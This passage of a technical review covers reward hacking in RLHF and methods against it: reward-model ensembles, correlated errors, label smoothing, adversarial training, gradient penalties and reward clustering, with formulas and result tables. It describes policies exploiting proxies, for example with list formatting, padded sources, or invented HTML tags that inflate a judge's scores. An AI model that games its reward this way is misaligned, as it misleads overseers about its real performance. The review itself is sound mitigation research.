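When the reward models in an ensemble were pretrained separately, output quality peaked higher and then declined less, but it still declined when the KL penalty was weak. The larger reward model used to judge quality was trained on the same preference data as the ensemble, so it may have missed some errors. PaLM 2, which was not trained on that data, found more reward hacking.

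Some faults affected the whole ensemble. In the preference data, about 8% of the assistant's answers were lists, among both preferred and rejected answers. After reinforcement learning, the share was about 50%, both for the ensemble and for three of its five members used alone. In the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward measured factual consistency, summaries became shorter and contained fewer numbers, since a summary that makes fewer claims is less likely to contain an error. Ensembles gave only small gains on that task.

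### Agreement without correctness

Shared errors put a limit on averaging. Suppose every model's error has variance σ², and the average correlation between two models' errors is ρ. The error of the mean then has variance

σ² · [1/k + ρ · (k − 1)/k],

and the expected variance between the models' scores is

σ² · (1 − ρ) · (k − 1)/k.

*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) uses these formulas to show that disagreement is a poor measure of risk, because it is lowest when averaging reduces error least. With five models and independent errors, the disagreement is 0.8σ² and the remaining error is 0.2σ². When the errors have a correlation of 0.9, the disagreement falls to 0.08σ² and the remaining error rises to 0.92σ².

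Adding more models doesn't solve the problem of correlated errors. If the correlation between models' errors is 0.5, five models reduce the error variance only as much as 1.67 independent models would, and no number of models can match two independent ones. In one of Afrin and Shihab's tests, four reward models reduced it about as much as 1.5 independent models would. That figure may be too low, because the researchers measured errors against another reward model, so any noise in its scores would appear as an error shared by all four models.

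No formula based on the scores alone can detect an error that all the models share. If five models all give a response a 3, its quality may be 3, or it may be 1 and every model overrates it by 2. Telling these cases apart takes outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a test of whether the answer works.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves a related result for the best policy under a KL penalty. As the ensemble size k grows, the policy trained on the ensemble's mean approaches the one trained on the average of every reward model the training procedure could produce. If that average equals the gold reward, the harm from proxy errors shrinks to zero at a rate of 1/√k. If the average is biased, the policy still learns to exploit the bias. The theorem doesn't help a developer choose how many models to train, because the multiplier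 in its worst-case bound can reach about 5 billion with scores between −1 and 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.1.

Optimisation makes even rare shared errors important. Suppose that each of four reward models independently overrates 1% of bad responses. All four then overrate the same bad response only once in 100 million. If all four also overrate another 0.1% of bad responses for a common reason, these shared errors are 100,000 times as common as the coincidental ones, and they are the ones that a policy trained on the minimum of the four scores will find.

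### The same threshold or the same gap

An ensemble adds nothing when its members apply the same rule. Suppose four checkers each score a report 1 if it has at least three sources and 0 otherwise. They agree on every report, so the variance is zero and the mean and minimum both equal the original reward, which still jumps from 0 to 1 at three sources and is flat on either side.

Averaging can make a reward less coarse, but only if the checkers have different thresholds. If the four checkers require two, three, four and five sources, their mean rises in steps of 0.25 as a report goes from one source to five. Their minimum equals the strictest checker's score, so it still has a single jump, at five sources. Even with different thresholds, a policy can still raise the mean by padding its report with irrelevant sources.

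Gaps in the training data, such as a lack of comparisons containing emojis, cause a similar problem, because models that started from the same language model may all extrapolate in the same direction. Eisenstein and colleagues note that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between preferred and rejected responses but can underestimate it far from the training data, where optimisation may take the policy.

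An alternative is to measure how unfamiliar a response is. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of methods for estimating reward uncertainty, includes one that needs only a single scoring layer. If z is the vector that a language model computes for a response, the uncertainty is

√(zᵀH⁻¹z), where H = a·I + Σ (z_chosen − z_rejected)(z_chosen − z_rejected)ᵀ.

The sum covers all training pairs, I is the identity matrix and a is a positive constant. If a = 1 and a feature varies independently of the others, a response with one unit of that feature has an uncertainty of 1 when no pair differed in it. After 99 pairs that each differed by one unit, the uncertainty falls to 0.1. An untested bonus for emojis would therefore carry a large penalty, provided that the vector represents emojis.

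*Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) derives a similar penalty from how far a response's features lie from those of the starting policy's responses. Neither penalty relies on disagreement between reward models, so both can still apply when the models share an error. However, both can also penalise an unusually good response because it is unfamiliar.

### Cheaper forms

Five full reward models take about five times as long to train and run as one. A common way to save computation is to attach several small scoring networks, or heads, to the output of a single language model, the backbone. Most of the computation happens in the backbone, so sharing it saves time, but none of the heads can use information that its output leaves out. If the backbone gives a working program and a broken one nearly the same vector, the heads have little information to distinguish them.

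Heads can also become too similar during training, so the version in *RewardUQ* pulls each head towards its own random starting values. This pull has little effect where the comparisons strongly favour certain scores. Elsewhere, the heads keep some of their initial differences and so disagree when data are missing, as they should.

Low-rank adapters allow more variety among the members of an ensemble. An adapter leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and adds to each the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a rank-16 adapter has about 131,000 parameters, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix. Five adapters therefore take little storage, but each changes the calculation throughout the network, so scoring a response still takes five passes. Another method trains one model and scores each response several times, switching off random parts of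 the model's final vector each time.

*RewardUQ* compared the accuracy and calibration of these methods on models from the Qwen3 family. No method was consistently best, and the choice of starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Small heads worked much better on a starting model already trained as a reward model, while adapters depended less on the starting model. The comparison did not include policy training, so it can't show which method best prevents over-optimisation.

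WARM (weight averaged reward models) averages the parameters of several reward models into one model, so scoring takes no more computation than with a single reward model. This works best if the models start from the same parameters and stay close to them. For small changes, a model's score is approximately linear in its parameters, so the averaged model's score is close to the average of the separate scores. This approximation can fail when the changes are large. Hahami and colleagues point out that merging also discards the disagreement between the models, so a developer can no longer use the minimum score or a variance penalty.

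In *UMM-RM*, Fu and Xue (2026) merge parts of a single model instead. They start with a fine-tuned language model and make eight copies, called experts, of some of its layers. One shared expert processes every token, and a router chooses two, four or six of the other seven for each token. After training the model on preference data, they combine the experts into one ordinary reward model by weighted averaging. The shared expert has a weight of 0.75, and they reuse 1,000 of the training comparisons to divide the remaining 0.25 among the others.

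The costs below are for a reward model of 1.1 billion parameters and batches of 32 responses.

| Method | Training time | Time to score a batch |
|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 1 hour | 382 ms |
| UMM-RM | 2 hours | 382 ms |
| Same experts, not merged | 1.5 hours | 914 ms |
| Ensemble of four | 4 hours | 1,544 ms |

In PPO training with a single reward model, the gold reward rose and then collapsed. With UMM-RM, it peaked higher and fell less. The versions trained with four or six chosen experts also generally earned a higher gold reward than WARM and the ordinary ensembles. When an AI judge compared the final policies' answers, the six-expert version beat the mean of four models on 22.0% of prompts, lost on 17.6% and tied on the rest. The four-expert version won on 11.8% and lost on 17.1%.

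The advantage over ordinary ensembles is therefore small and depends on the settings. The improvement over a single reward model is also hard to interpret because that model was so poor, ranking only 44.6% of pairs correctly on one set of helpfulness comparisons, which is worse than guessing. The gold model was also trained on the same preference data as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors.

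### Did the early gains hold?

Later experiments support the finding that several reward models are usually better than one, but give less support to the claim that taking the minimum or penalising variance is better than taking the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues had already found that the mean performed best or close to best in most of their tests. In Fu and Xue's comparison, the policy trained on the mean was also the hardest of the three ensemble policies for UMM-RM to beat. The six-expert version of UMM-RM won 28.3% of comparisons against the policy trained on the minimum and lost 11.5%, a much wider margin than against the policy trained on the mean.

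Afrin and Shihab compared the rules on 120 school maths problems, using five reward models to choose among 32 attempts at each by a very small language model. For 44 of the problems, at least one attempt was correct. The mean selected a correct attempt for 12 problems, the minimum and the variance penalty for 13 each, and the best single reward model for 9. The differences between the mean and the other rules were not statistically significant. Using five reward models instead of one raised accuracy by an average of 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 5.8. The ensemble reduced overestimation but still failed to select a correct attempt for most of the 44 problems that had one.

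Using models from different companies does not guarantee protection either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model learned to solve maths problems without access to the correct answers. Its reward was the average log-probability of "Yes" from four evaluators: the model itself and frozen models from the Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The reward was smoother than with a single evaluator, and accuracy improved at first, but with longer training accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. The experiment did not test whether using the minimum of the four scores would have delayed the decline.

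## Smoother reward models and flatter optima

Ensembles expose errors by comparing several reward models' scores for the same response. Other methods compare a single reward model's scores for similar responses. If similar responses have similar true quality, a large gap between their scores means at least one score is wrong.

The Lipschitz condition makes this idea precise. A reward R meets it if some constant L satisfies

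|R(a₁) − R(a₂)| ≤ L · distance(a₁, a₂)

for every pair of responses a₁ and a₂ to the same prompt. The premise is that true quality meets the condition with a fairly small L. A threshold or a narrow peak in the proxy then violates it.

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models for such violations. It altered the questions and answers in RewardBench in 28 ways that should leave the ranking unchanged, such as paraphrasing both answers or adding typos. Changing a few words reversed a preference of Skywork's 27-billion-parameter reward model, one of the best on the original benchmark. In RewardBench's maths problems, correct solutions always give the final answer in a box, and wrong ones give it under a heading. When the researchers swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%.

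### Softer labels

One way to smooth a reward model is to smooth its training labels. A comparison normally has a label of 1, meaning that the chosen response should win with certainty. When data are scarce, such labels can push a response's score up without limit. Label smoothing replaces every 1 with a lower number, such as 0.9. The loss is then smallest when the chosen response scores log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, higher than the rejected one, so training stops widening the gap at that point.

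Iterative data smoothing, which Zhu and colleagues proposed in 2024, softens each label by a different amount:

1. Give every comparison the label y = 1.
2. Train the reward model on the loss −y · log σ(D) − (1 − y) · log σ(−D), where D is the chosen response's lead.
3. Replace each label with (1 − m) · y + m · σ(D), a blend of the old label and the model's current prediction.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, and keep the version of the model with the lowest loss on separate validation comparisons.

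For language models, the researchers set m to 0.7. If the reward model has learned nothing about a pair and keeps predicting 0.5, the label falls from 1 to 0.65, then 0.55, then 0.51. If it predicts 0.9 because many comparisons support the label, the label settles near 0.9. Rare comparisons therefore turn into ties before they can move the scores much, while common ones keep most of their influence. Training must still stop in time, because in the paper's simplified analysis the scores of any two responses that have each beaten the other eventually drift to a tie.

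Zhu and colleagues first simulated 60 comparisons among 10 or 20 responses. In a single random run, ordinary training overfitted, while the loss with smoothed labels kept falling and the policy reached the best response. They then trained reward models of 125 million to 3 billion parameters on dialogue data, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold standard. Ordinary reward models began to overfit after one or two passes, and policies trained on them over-optimised within a few thousand steps. With smoothed labels, the gold reward kept rising. But the policy had only 125 million parameters, and labels that come from the reward model's own predictions can't correct a bias it has already learned.

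### Protecting a language model's features

Developers usually give a reward model a new scoring layer with random starting values. Training this layer can distort the features that the language model learned from far more text than any preference dataset contains. Yang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs*, therefore keep the original output layer alongside the scoring layer and train both on the same features. The loss is

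(1 − α) · comparison loss + α · text loss.

In the simplest version, the text loss falls as the model gives the chosen response a higher probability. The researchers call the resulting model a generalizable reward model (GRM).

They arrived at this loss by imagining a policy that attacks the reward model. Training would then minimise

comparison loss + γ · max over π of [E[r] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)].

The second term is the highest KL-penalised reward that any policy could get from the reward model, so minimising it discourages isolated high scores. Substituting the formula for the best policy turns the expression into a comparison loss plus text losses. GRM departs from this derivation by giving the text losses their own output layer, so the derivation motivates the method but does not guarantee that it works.

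The table shows the accuracy of 2-billion-parameter reward models trained on 40,000 comparisons. The last two columns show accuracy on prompts and responses unlike the training data.

| Reward model | Similar data | HHH-Alignment | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 68.8% | 70.3% | 69.1% |
| Original features frozen | 63.9% | 68.6% | 68.2% |
| Label smoothing | 68.5% | 68.8% | 71.9% |
| Ensemble of three | 69.9% | 72.2% | 71.1% |
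| GRM | 71.5% | 78.7% | 73.0% |

Freezing the language model's original features gave the worst results, so those features aren't enough by themselves. GRM's accuracy on RewardBench's reasoning questions was 77.0% with a linear scoring layer and 61.5% with a nonlinear one, compared with 64.8% for the standard reward model.

With 7-billion-parameter reward models, best-of-405 sampling reached a gold reward of about 1.5 with GRM and 0.5 with the standard model. Under PPO, the gold reward fell early in training with the standard model and kept rising with GRM. Yang and colleagues measured accuracy and gold reward but not smoothness, so the gains may come from better features rather than from smoothness.

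### Paraphrases

Wu and colleagues impose smoothness more directly, by adding a penalty when the reward model gives a response and its paraphrase different scores. This is a limited form of the Lipschitz condition, since it covers only paraphrases generated by a language model. The table shows accuracy before and after the alterations described above.

| Questions | Standard, original | Standard, altered | With penalty, original | With penalty, altered |
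|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The penalty lowered the reward model's accuracy on the original questions in all four categories. On altered questions, it raised accuracy in every category except safety, where accuracy fell. The gains included alterations that were not paraphrases. When the researchers used the reward models to improve a language model's answers, answers improved with the penalised reward model won up to 59% of comparisons against those improved with the standard one.

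### Training on attacks

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) search for false peaks and train them away. They train one policy purely to attack the reward model. Its reward is

r₁ − λ · r₂,

where r₁ is the score from the target reward model, r₂ is the score from a second reward model, and λ is between 8 and 12. If r₁ is no higher than the starting policy's average for the prompt, the attacker gets a much lower reward. It therefore learns to write responses that the target scores highly and the second model scores very badly.

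The attacks exposed a different weakness in each of three leading reward models. Skywork's 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that only repeated the prompt. A 70-billion-parameter model from Nvidia gave high scores to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and a 340-billion-parameter one gave them to text without punctuation. Human judges confirmed that the attacks succeeded in 100%, 83% and 79% of cases, respectively.

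The researchers then paired each attack with an ordinary response, labelled the ordinary one as better, and retrained the reward model with about 1,000 of these pairs added to its training data. After two rounds, the attacks stopped working. Policies trained on the new reward model stayed better than the starting policy for two to three times as many steps as usual, though their peak quality rose only slightly. The method tripled the total computation. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks resembled one another. The attacker also can't find an error that both reward models share.

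Bukharin and colleagues also tried the smallest kind of attack, which replaces words with synonyms. In a test with a gold reward model, this made the target reward model score a worse response higher for 18.8% of prompts. But it never produced a response that the target scored above average and the gold model scored far below normal, whereas the trained attacker did so for every test prompt. The worst errors lay far from ordinary responses, so a penalty that covers only paraphrases of ordinary responses may miss those errors.

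*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) has the related aim of training a reward model free of overestimates, so that a developer could optimise a policy against it without a KL penalty.

### Sharp pairs

A third option leaves the reward model unchanged and steers the policy away from places where the model's scores change abruptly. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that such abrupt changes imply errors in the scores.

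Choose a distance δ and a score gap K. Two responses to the same prompt form a sharp pair if they are at most δ apart and their proxy scores differ by more than K. Let P be the probability that two responses sampled from the policy form a sharp pair. If the true reward is Lipschitz with constant L, and K is greater than Lδ, the proxy's average comparison loss exceeds that of the true reward by at least

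2 · (σ(K) − σ(Lδ))² · P.

The proof starts with a single sharp pair. The true rewards differ by at most Lδ, so the true probability p that annotators prefer the first response lies between 1 − σ(Lδ) and σ(Lδ). The proxy scores differ by more than K, so they imply a probability q that is either above σ(K) or below 1 − σ(K). Therefore p and q differ by at least σ(K) − σ(Lδ). The extra loss on the pair is the KL divergence between Bernoulli distributions with probabilities p and q, which is at least 2(p − q)². The extra loss on every other pair is at least zero, so averaging over all pairs gives the bound.

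With K = 3 and Lδ = 0.5, each sharp pair adds at least 0.22 to the loss. If 10% of pairs are sharp, the average loss is at least 0.022 too high. The bound is very loose for large gaps, because it can never exceed 0.5 per pair. For example, Skywork V1 scores Djokovic and Farah 18 points apart, though both are correct answers to the Wimbledon question. If annotators have no preference between them, that gap adds about 8.3 to the loss.

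A second result connects sharp pairs to the policy's parameters. A maximum of the proxy reward is flat if small changes to the parameters, in any direction, barely lower the average reward. The proof uses a simplified policy whose response is a point in a continuous space, equal to a mean plus normally distributed noise Z. At a flat maximum, moving the mean slightly hardly changes the average reward, so the reward must slope gently near the mean. If the slope also changes only gradually, no sharp pair can occur within some radius r of the mean, and

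P ≤ 2 · P(‖Z‖ > r).

A flatter maximum allows a larger r, so sharp pairs become less likely.

### A penalty on the gradient

To favour flat maxima, Ackermann and colleagues add a penalty to the training loss:

loss + (γ/2) · ‖gradient of the loss‖².

The gradient is zero at the top of any smooth peak, however narrow. But the parameters never stay exactly there during training, because each batch of samples moves them a little. Near a narrow peak, even a small move produces a large gradient and therefore a large penalty.

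The gradient of this penalty involves second derivatives, which are too expensive to calculate in full for a language model. The researchers approximate it by measuring the gradient twice:

1. Sample responses, score them and calculate the gradient g₁ of the loss.
2. Temporarily move the parameters by ε · g₁, with ε = 0.001.
3. Calculate the gradient g₂ at the new position, using the same responses and scores.
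4. Return to the original position and update the policy with g₁ + γ · (g₂ − g₁)/ε.

In principle, step 3 requires new responses from the shifted policy, but reusing the old ones worked well and saved most of the computation. In one maths experiment, generating responses took 7.4 seconds per step. The update took 0.15 seconds with the penalty and 0.06 seconds without it.

The researchers tested the method as a complete replacement for the KL penalty. The first table shows how often a policy's answers to general instructions beat reference answers.

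| Regularisation | 0.5 billion parameters | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 12.8% | 20.6% | 26.3% |
| None | 12.8% | 21.7% | 44.2% |
| KL penalty | 16.9% | 27.6% | 52.8% |
| Gradient penalty | 18.5% | 29.2% | 59.2% |

The gradient penalty did best at every policy size, although its lead over the KL penalty was small for the two smaller policies. GPT-4.1 Nano both labelled the training comparisons and judged the final answers, so the test can't reveal errors that the reward model learned from its labels.

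The second table shows accuracy on GSM8K school maths problems. The rule-based reward gave up to 2 points for correctness and up to 3 for format. In the other runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter judge with access to the correct solution scored correctness.

| Regularisation | Rules, 0.5 billion | Rules, 1.5 billion | Judge, 0.5 billion | Judge, 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 3.0% | 37.5% | 3.0% | 37.5% |
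| None | 52.1% | 72.9% | 20.7% | 1.9% |
| KL penalty | 44.2% | 72.4% | 24.2% | 55.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2% | 75.7% | 41.0% | 67.8% |

The gains were largest with the judge, which was also the easiest reward to exploit. Without regularisation, policies learned to inflate its scores with extra brackets and invented HTML tags. In the run with the smaller policy, the size of the gradient rose just as true accuracy began to collapse. A developer could monitor this without a gold reward. With the gradient penalty, the 1.5-billion-parameter judge produced a policy as accurate as a 4-billion-parameter judge did without it, in slightly less time.

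With rule-based rewards, the unregularised policy concentrated on the easy format points, while the policy trained with the gradient penalty had slightly worse formatting but more correct answers. On the most difficult questions in the harder MATH dataset, the unregularised policy's accuracy rose from 11.7% to 15.2% in the first 250 steps, then fell to 14.3%. Accuracy reached 16.2% with the gradient penalty. Sharp pairs don't easily explain these gains, because the proof assumes that the proxy changes gradually, and a pass/fail reward changes abruptly. More stable training may explain them better.

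### Reference resets

Reference resets, an existing technique, may work for the same reason. The ordinary KL penalty measures distance from the starting policy throughout training. With reference resets, the current policy becomes the new reference at regular intervals.

One might think that resets merely weaken the penalty. If each stage reaches its best policy, the first gives π₁ ∝ π₀ · exp(r/β), the second gives π₂ ∝ π₁ · exp(r/β), and so on. After i stages, the policy is

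π_i ∝ π₀ · exp(i · r/β),

the same policy that a single stage with a penalty of β/i would reach. Three stages with β = 0.3 should therefore match one stage with β = 0.1.

In practice, no fixed β did as well as resets when Ackermann and colleagues trained a 1-billion-parameter policy to summarise Reddit posts. Gradually lowering β helped, but not enough to match resets. The table shows how often a gold reward model scored the policy's summary higher than a human one.

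| Policy | GRPO with a fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 1 billion | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia, 2.8 billion | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 82.5% | 82.0% |

The researchers argue that ordinary gradient descent drifts towards flatter regions if it continues after the reward has levelled off, and that resets give it time to do so. In a run with the smaller Pythia model, the gradient jumped after each reset and shrank once the reward stabilised. Sharpness, measured as the largest drop in reward across 32 small random changes to the parameters, fell with it, as did the reward model's comparison loss on the policy's current responses. This supports the link between flatness and accuracy, but all three could also have fallen simply because training was settling down. The researchers add that resets may also help because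 the penalty keeps the policy near the good region it found in the previous stage.

### Advantages with an uncertain sign

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ono, Ackermann and colleagues (2026) consider small changes to the reward model instead of the policy. If the sign of a response's advantage is wrong, the update pushes the policy in the wrong direction. Their method measures how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to reverse the sign.

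That layer computes the score w · h + b from a response's feature vector h. With a group's mean score as the baseline, the advantage of response j is

A_j = w · (h_j − h̄),

where h̄ is the group's average feature vector. Changing w by a vector of length ε changes this advantage by at most ε · ‖h_j − h̄‖. The smallest change that can reverse the sign is therefore

Δ_j = |A_j| / ‖h_j − h̄‖.

The method replaces each advantage with its worst case over all changes of length up to ε, which means multiplying it by 1 − ε/Δ_j. Suppose ε = 0.1 and two responses are each a distance of 2 from the average. If the first has an advantage of 0.5, its Δ is 0.25 and the advantage shrinks to 0.3. If the second has an advantage of 0.1, its Δ is 0.05, and the multiplier of −1 turns the advantage into −0.1. Such reversals are common. The researchers set ε separately for each batch, and in the main runs with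 the smallest policy they chose it to reverse the advantages of 40% of responses.

Δ_j is a slope, the score difference per unit of distance. This method leaves a score almost unchanged when the slope is steep, whereas Ackermann and colleagues treat a steep slope as evidence of an error. The two approaches are compatible because they measure distance differently. A linear layer can't produce a slope steeper than the length of w, so the scores always meet the Lipschitz condition in the reward model's own feature space. A large Δ_j means only that most of the difference between the response and the average lies in the direction that determines the score. A confident error can also have a large Δ_j, and the method then barely corrects it.

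The table shows win rates against reference responses. The ensemble uses three smaller reward models and a penalty for disagreement.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia 1 billion | Summaries, Qwen 1.5 billion | Instructions, Qwen 1.5 billion | Instructions, Qwen 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 15.7% | 27.3% | 37.8% | 47.9% |
| Dr. GRPO | 21.0% | 66.9% | 26.9% | 42.3% |
| Ensemble | 6.1% | 59.6% | 38.3% | 46.9% |
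| Sign robustness | 60.0% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 50.8% |

Sign robustness performed best in five of six set-ups. The exception was summarisation with the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy, where a method that modifies reward model training did best, at 78.3%. In the smallest policy's runs, the share of advantages with the wrong sign grew during ordinary training but stayed much lower with sign robustness. Sign robustness added negligible computation.

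The method still needs a KL penalty. With β = 0.001, the gold reward collapsed with or without the method. A stronger penalty might have achieved much of the gain without the method. Ono and colleagues used β = 0.01 for the smallest policy, and ordinary training reached only 21.0%. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments with the same task, policy size and gold model, ordinary training reached 62.2% after a search over β values from 0.03 to 0.08. The two experiments may differ in other ways, such as the amount of preference data.

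### Similar responses of different quality

The premise behind smoothing fails when a small edit makes a large difference. One of RewardBench's geometry problems has the answer 76°, so a solution that ends in 77° is wrong, however similar the rest of the text. A reward model should score the correct and incorrect solutions very differently. It should do the same for Xie and colleagues' programs, which differ in one line that makes one of them wrong. Ackermann and colleagues acknowledge that the true reward for reasoning tasks may not be Lipschitz.

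Text also has no agreed measure of distance. Counting changed characters puts 76 close to 77 and Djokovic far from Farah. Ackermann and colleagues suggest measuring distance in meaning, perhaps with the internal features of the language model being trained. But Djokovic, Farah and Jack Sock are all professional tennis players. A suitable measure would have to put the two Wimbledon winners close together and Sock further away, and choosing one requires already knowing the correct answers.

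The proof about flat maxima applies even less directly to language models, because it assumes a policy that adds normal noise to a mean response, and text has no mean response. The bound on sharp pairs doesn't need this assumption, but it does require a measure of distance. The evidence that the gradient penalty works on language models is therefore experimental.

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, choose which differences between answers should matter, so they don't need a general distance. A language model lists the qualities that a good answer to each question needs, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites answers to improve or worsen one of these qualities while changing as little else as possible. The reward model learns to prefer the better version, so it becomes more sensitive to small but important edits. To teach it to ignore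 irrelevant differences, the researchers attach pairs of answers to an unrelated question and label them as ties, because neither answer is useful there and length or style shouldn't decide between them.

This training raised average accuracy on RewardBench by up to 5.4 percentage points, with gains of up to 13.2 on safety and 7.2 on reasoning. Wu and colleagues' paraphrase penalty lowered accuracy on the original questions in both categories. The comparison is indirect because the reward models and training data differ, but it suggests that smoothing helps most when it applies only to differences that don't affect quality. This approach relies on a language model to recognise those differences.

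### Flat but wrong

A flat optimum in the policy's parameters differs from a plateau in the reward model's scores. A policy can be at a flat optimum even when the reward model scores bad responses well below good ones, as long as small changes to the parameters don't make the policy write many bad responses.

If every response the policy writes gets the same reward, the gradient and the gradient penalty are both zero, whether the responses are all excellent or all useless. Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could therefore favour a flat but incorrect maximum, where the gradient would be a misleading warning sign. They saw no such maximum in their experiments and knew of no proxy that has one. But Egashira and colleagues' checker that accepted nearly correct sums seems to have one, since almost every wrong answer eventually passed.

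The theorem on sharp pairs can't be used to detect this either, because a plateau contains no sharp pairs, so the bound is zero even when the actual error is large. If two responses on a plateau differ in true reward by 2, the proxy's loss on that pair is 0.69, compared with 0.37 for the true reward. Fresh comparisons of the policy's responses, labelled by people or a trusted gold model, would reveal the difference. If annotators consistently prefer some responses that the proxy scores equally, the policy has reached a plateau that hides differences in quality. If they have no preference, the responses may be equally good or equally bad, and telling which requires comparisons with responses from outside the plateau.

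## Grouping, capping and grading scores

Two responses should get the same score if and only if they are equally good. Developers can therefore have reason to merge or cap the scores of a reward model that separates responses too finely, or to keep a judge's middle grades instead of reducing every verdict to pass or fail. Researchers published arguments for both approaches in 2026.

### Two kinds of accuracy

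Benchmarks for reward models mostly use pairs in which one response is better. Viswanathan and colleagues also test pairs of equally good responses. They assume that each response has a true utility u, a whole number, so many responses to a prompt can share the same value. With a tolerance ε, below which a gap between scores counts as a tie, they define

discriminative ability: D(ε) = P(r(a) > r(b) + ε, given that u(a) > u(b))

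specificity: S(ε) = P(|r(a) − r(b)| ≤ ε, given that u(a) = u(b)).

The Wimbledon test had six correct names and two wrong ones. At a tolerance of 3, Skywork V1 had a discriminative ability of 83.3% and a specificity of only 25%.

With no tolerance, a continuous reward has a specificity of zero, because two scores are almost never identical. A larger tolerance raises specificity but lowers discriminative ability. To find the best compromise, Viswanathan and colleagues assume that a score equals the utility plus an error spread evenly between −½ and ½. Such errors are too small to reverse the order of two responses with different utilities, so the reward model would look perfect on an ordinary benchmark.

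Take two responses whose utilities differ by 1. The gap between their scores is 1 plus the difference between two errors, and it falls below ε with probability ε²/2. For two equally good responses, the gap comes from the errors alone, and it exceeds ε with probability (1 − ε)². Therefore

D(ε) = 1 − ε²/2

S(ε) = 1 − (1 − ε)²

and the average of the two is ½ + ε − ¾ε². Its slope, 1 − (3/2)ε, is zero at ε = 2/3, where discriminative ability is 7/9, specificity is 8/9 and their average is 5/6. No tolerance gives a higher average. If there are only two levels of utility, a single cutoff halfway between them scores 1 on both measures.

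This result is perfect only if errors never push a score across the cutoff, and normally distributed errors sometimes do. Suppose the two levels are two standard deviations apart. The raw scores rank the better response higher in 92% of pairs and lower in 8%. With the cutoff, 71% of pairs are in the right order, 2.5% are in the wrong order and 27% tie. The cutoff turns most of the wrong rankings into ties, but also many of the right ones. Viswanathan and colleagues prove that the cutoff still has the higher average of D and S at every tolerance below 1. That average weights the two equally, which won't suit every developer.

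The argument also depends on utility coming in whole steps. If quality varies continuously, no two responses are exactly equal, even when their scores tie. Viswanathan and colleagues reply that people can perceive only a limited number of differences.

### Reward clustering

In practice, the developer doesn't know where the levels lie. Viswanathan and colleagues' method, reward clustering, uses the reward model's own uncertainty to decide which scores to merge:

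1. Score each response, then score it four more times with dropout, which randomly switches off 2% of the reward model's units. The standard deviation of these four scores is the response's uncertainty.
2. For each pair of responses to a prompt, treat the two scores as normally distributed and calculate the probability that they differ by less than a chosen amount Δ.
3. Sort the responses into groups in which every pair has a probability above a chosen level p*.
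4. Replace each response's score with the rank of its group.

If two scores differ by d and have uncertainties σ₁ and σ₂, the probability in step 2 is

Φ((Δ − d)/s) − Φ((−Δ − d)/s), where s = √(σ₁² + σ₂²)

and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Skywork V1, the researchers set Δ to 10 and p* to 0.8, using 13 handwritten prompts to choose the values. The method made GRPO training about 15% slower.

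This example groups seven of the eight Wimbledon answers, assuming that each score has an uncertainty of 2 (an invented figure). Djokovic scored −1.3 and Hsieh Su-wei, a doubles champion, scored −8.2. The probability that these scores differ by less than 10 is 0.86, so the two share a group with Hsieh's doubles partner. Farah and his partner are in the lower group with the two wrong answers. Grouping removes Jack Sock's half-point lead over Farah, but it can't move Farah into the higher group with the other winners.

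The table shows results on the Ties section of RewardBench 2, where many prompts have several acceptable answers. The tolerance for each prompt was a tenth of the spread of its scores.

| Reward model | Discriminative ability, raw | Discriminative ability, clustered | Specificity, raw | Specificity, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 99.2% | 97.4% | 42.4% | 52.5% |
| Skywork V2 | 98.1% | 96.0% | 45.2% | 50.4% |
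| GRM | 97.0% | 82.6% | 41.4% | 78.5% |
| ArmoRM | 93.3% | 85.4% | 35.4% | 56.0% |

GRM gained the most specificity and lost the most discriminative ability. Averaging the scores from the dropout passes did not help, so the gain came from the grouping. A simple cutoff at the median score raised specificity to about 60% but lowered discriminative ability to about 67%.

Clustering lowered all four reward models' scores on the benchmark's combined measure, and GRM fell from 67.7 to 45.1. Most of that measure depends on whether every acceptable answer scores higher than every wrong one, so a single tie between an acceptable answer and a wrong one fails the whole prompt. Viswanathan and colleagues object that the measure tolerates large differences between equally good answers. Training a policy is a better test than either measure.

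### Training on clustered rewards

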